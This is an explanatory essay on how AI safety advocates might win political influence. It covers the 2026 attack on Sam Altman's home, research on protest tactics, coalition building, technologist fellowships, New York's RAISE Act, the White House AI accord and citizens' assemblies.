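On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives' names and addresses. The man had written online about existential risk. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the same house, but released them pending investigation.

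The man arrested for the petrol bomb had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Some social media users with no apparent link to AI safety celebrated the attack. Industry figures, including OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

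Transformer argues that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because the movement frightened people before giving them a political outlet. It notes that decades of climate activism have not produced similar violence against oil executives. It is reasonable to hope that a political outlet would help prevent violence, but this case doesn't support that hope well, since the suspect had already found a peaceful campaign group and talked to its members.

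Research suggests that disruption and violence have different effects on moderate campaigners. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports a survey of people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The survey can't prove that the blockade caused this. Social Change Lab, a British research group whose staff worked on the study, also credits Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades with making home insulation a prominent issue, on which moderate groups then won policy changes.

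Violence is more likely to backfire. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He used rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to separate the effect of violent protest from other differences between places. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. A riot differs from an attack by one person, and nobody has measured how the attack on Altman's home affected public opinion. But the attack immediately gave the industry an argument against its critics, including those who had nothing to do with the attack.

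### The case for a mass movement

Supporters of a mass movement recognise that extinction is a poor recruiting message. Alex McCoy, who works on building left-wing support at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. He sees these as symptoms of the same problem, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power. Loss of human control over AI would be the extreme result.

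On this view, organisers should begin with the people AI already affects, because they will fight hardest. These include graduates who can't find work, low-paid content moderators in Nairobi and women whose faces appear in fake sexual images. According to a 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation, women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, though few women work in technical AI safety. McCoy adds that Congress will eventually pass a law on AI, and whichever groups have organised by then will shape it.

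Some unusual alliances already exist. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge and AI companies to be accountable.

Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would make the wrong demands. Policies that attract many supporters, such as data-centre bans, may do little about catastrophic risk, and legislators could satisfy the coalition without addressing that risk. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works at an AI evaluation company, expects safety specialists to be outnumbered by passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He cites data centres' water use as an issue where the two sides can't agree even on the facts.

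Leicht also worries that reckless allies would damage experts' reputations. The Center for AI Safety faced this risk after it hired John Sherman, a video producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

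Both sides worry about polarisation. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, says AI must avoid becoming a party issue the way climate change did. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. Yet CBS News reported that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre nearby while still voting for Republican candidates. Opinion has therefore begun to divide by party, but the dispute is not purely partisan.

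Public campaigns can also take too long for anyone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. But the law against the slave trade came twenty years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, and ending slavery itself took about three decades more.

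Leicht is right about data centres, because opposing them does little for safety. He is less convincing about the public as a whole, because independent safety standards are at least as popular as opposition to data centres. A coalition could organise around testing before release, legal liability or protection for whistleblowers, all of which help people worried about jobs or children as well as those worried about extinction. That would avoid much of the dilution he fears, but it wouldn't solve the problem of reckless allies, and a campaign for technical standards may not excite many people.

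### Technologists in government

A legislator who wants a safety standard needs staff who can evaluate proposals. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with knowledge of emerging technology to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. These fellowships suit computing professionals who want to influence policy without joining an AI company or a campaign.

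Horizon also shows how the arrangement can cause distrust. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Horizon fellows were working in the defence, homeland security and state departments and for two congressional committees important to AI policy. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded Horizon. Critics said the donor was buying attention for speculative risks and that its preferred rules could help leading AI companies. Horizon said it did not tell fellows what policies to support. Even an independent fellow can owe her place to a donor who cares about one set of risks, so fellowships would be more trustworthy if several funders with different views paid for them.

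Briefings need less commitment. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings that ControlAI held with British parliamentarians. García Martínez found that very few were up to date on AI, and more than a third of those she briefed agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. By December 2025 the campaign had over 100 supporters in Parliament, according to The Guardian. This fits the claim that many policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the subject, although those who accept a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than others.

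Signatures have not yet led to legislation. The British government's September 2026 update on its AI plans listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one.

Expert testimony creates a public record, but a witness's interests can change, so legislators who rely on one witness may get contradictory advice. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two years later, he told another that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

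Former employees have less to gain from the rules they propose. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council heard from current and recently departed employees of AI companies, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take up safety*. A city has a say in which AI systems its agencies buy, even though it can't control how a company in California trains its models. Witnesses who know how models fail could therefore help it set conditions for suppliers.

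### What other professions add

The online essay *Thoughts On Expanding the AI Safety Community* argues that AI safety has focused too much on finding mathematicians and programmers. Economists, for example, study mechanism design, the design of rules under which people pursuing their own interests still produce the result society wants. They could work out how much of the cost of an accident a company should bear so that being careful costs it less than rushing.

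Lawyers can then explain where that approach fails. In the Newsweek discussion that Mills describes, Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk. A company can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than the company owns. Persily also named pre-deployment testing and incident reporting as safeguards, both of which operate before the worst harm occurs.

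The essay also cautions that established professionals may not be interested, and that a larger community will disagree more and be harder to coordinate. It suggests approaching the best people in each field and screening them. That might work for a research project, but it would be a poor way to build public support. One reader added that the field needs project managers and administrators, which matches Żurek's finding that it lacks experienced operators.

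### How New York passed an AI safety law

New York's RAISE Act combined these kinds of participation. Alex Bores sponsored it in the state assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state senate. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir, so he could write a technical bill and answer technical objections himself.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. It required the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The state could fine a company up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported the bill.

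Governor Kathy Hochul then took six months to decide on the bill, while technology companies and investors lobbied against it. She proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's SB 53, which the industry had come to accept. In December more than 150 parents urged her to sign the original version. She signed the bill that month, after legislators agreed to amendments. The final law dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California, and created a state office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

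A legislator with a computing background mattered most at the beginning, because without him New York might have had no bill. Eminent scientists then made the bill respectable. But neither he nor the scientists could protect its strongest provision once the decision was up to the governor alone, who was under pressure from the industry. Parents became involved late, and it is impossible to tell whether they saved any part of the bill. California's earlier law helped New York's bill pass but also weakened it, because the governor could use the California law as a ready-made alternative.

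### The US government in autumn 2026

The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but courts cannot enforce it.

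Outside auditors could be an improvement if they can see unreleased models and publish what they find. But auditors need a standard to check a company against, and a company that dislikes the result can leave a voluntary agreement without paying a fine. In the same week, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Five days later he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The United States and China had also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. That agreement is closer to what the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories wanted, though talking about an incident is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

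In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. The interviews ended the day before he signed the accord, so the poll didn't measure opinion of it.

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, according to Chow, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. Any bill they write would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to become federal law. Democrats also have no agreed plan. Sanders has called for a national ban on data centres, while Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, told the Newsweek discussion that some places need the investment. When asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, Mamo admitted there was not yet a robust set of answers.

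### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to consider an issue than a poll, which most people answer in a few minutes without hearing any counter-arguments. Organisers choose a small group at random, in proportions that match the population, and the members hear from experts, question them and write recommendations. Giving evidence to an assembly lets computing professionals inform the public without campaigning.

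Governments have sometimes acted on this kind of advice. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended that the country allow abortion. Parliament then held a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

Assemblies on AI have had much less effect. In 2023 the British group Connected by Data brought together 11 randomly chosen people to follow events around the government's AI Safety Summit. The panel asked for continuing public involvement in AI policy, but the government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to reply. In early 2024 Belgium invited 60 citizens to discuss AI over three weekends during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The panel met too late to influence the AI Act, the most important law on AI, because European negotiators had already agreed its terms in December 2023.

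In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The consultation was held online without expert witnesses, and Anthropic decided what to ask and which answer to keep. Participants had no say in whether the company should build more powerful models.

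The Irish assembly had a clear question from parliament and a politician's promise of a formal response. An AI assembly with both could decide, for example, what evidence a company must provide before it releases a model that can attack computer systems. Its members would hear from AI companies, security specialists and critics of the technology industry, and legislators would have to explain in public any recommendation they rejected.
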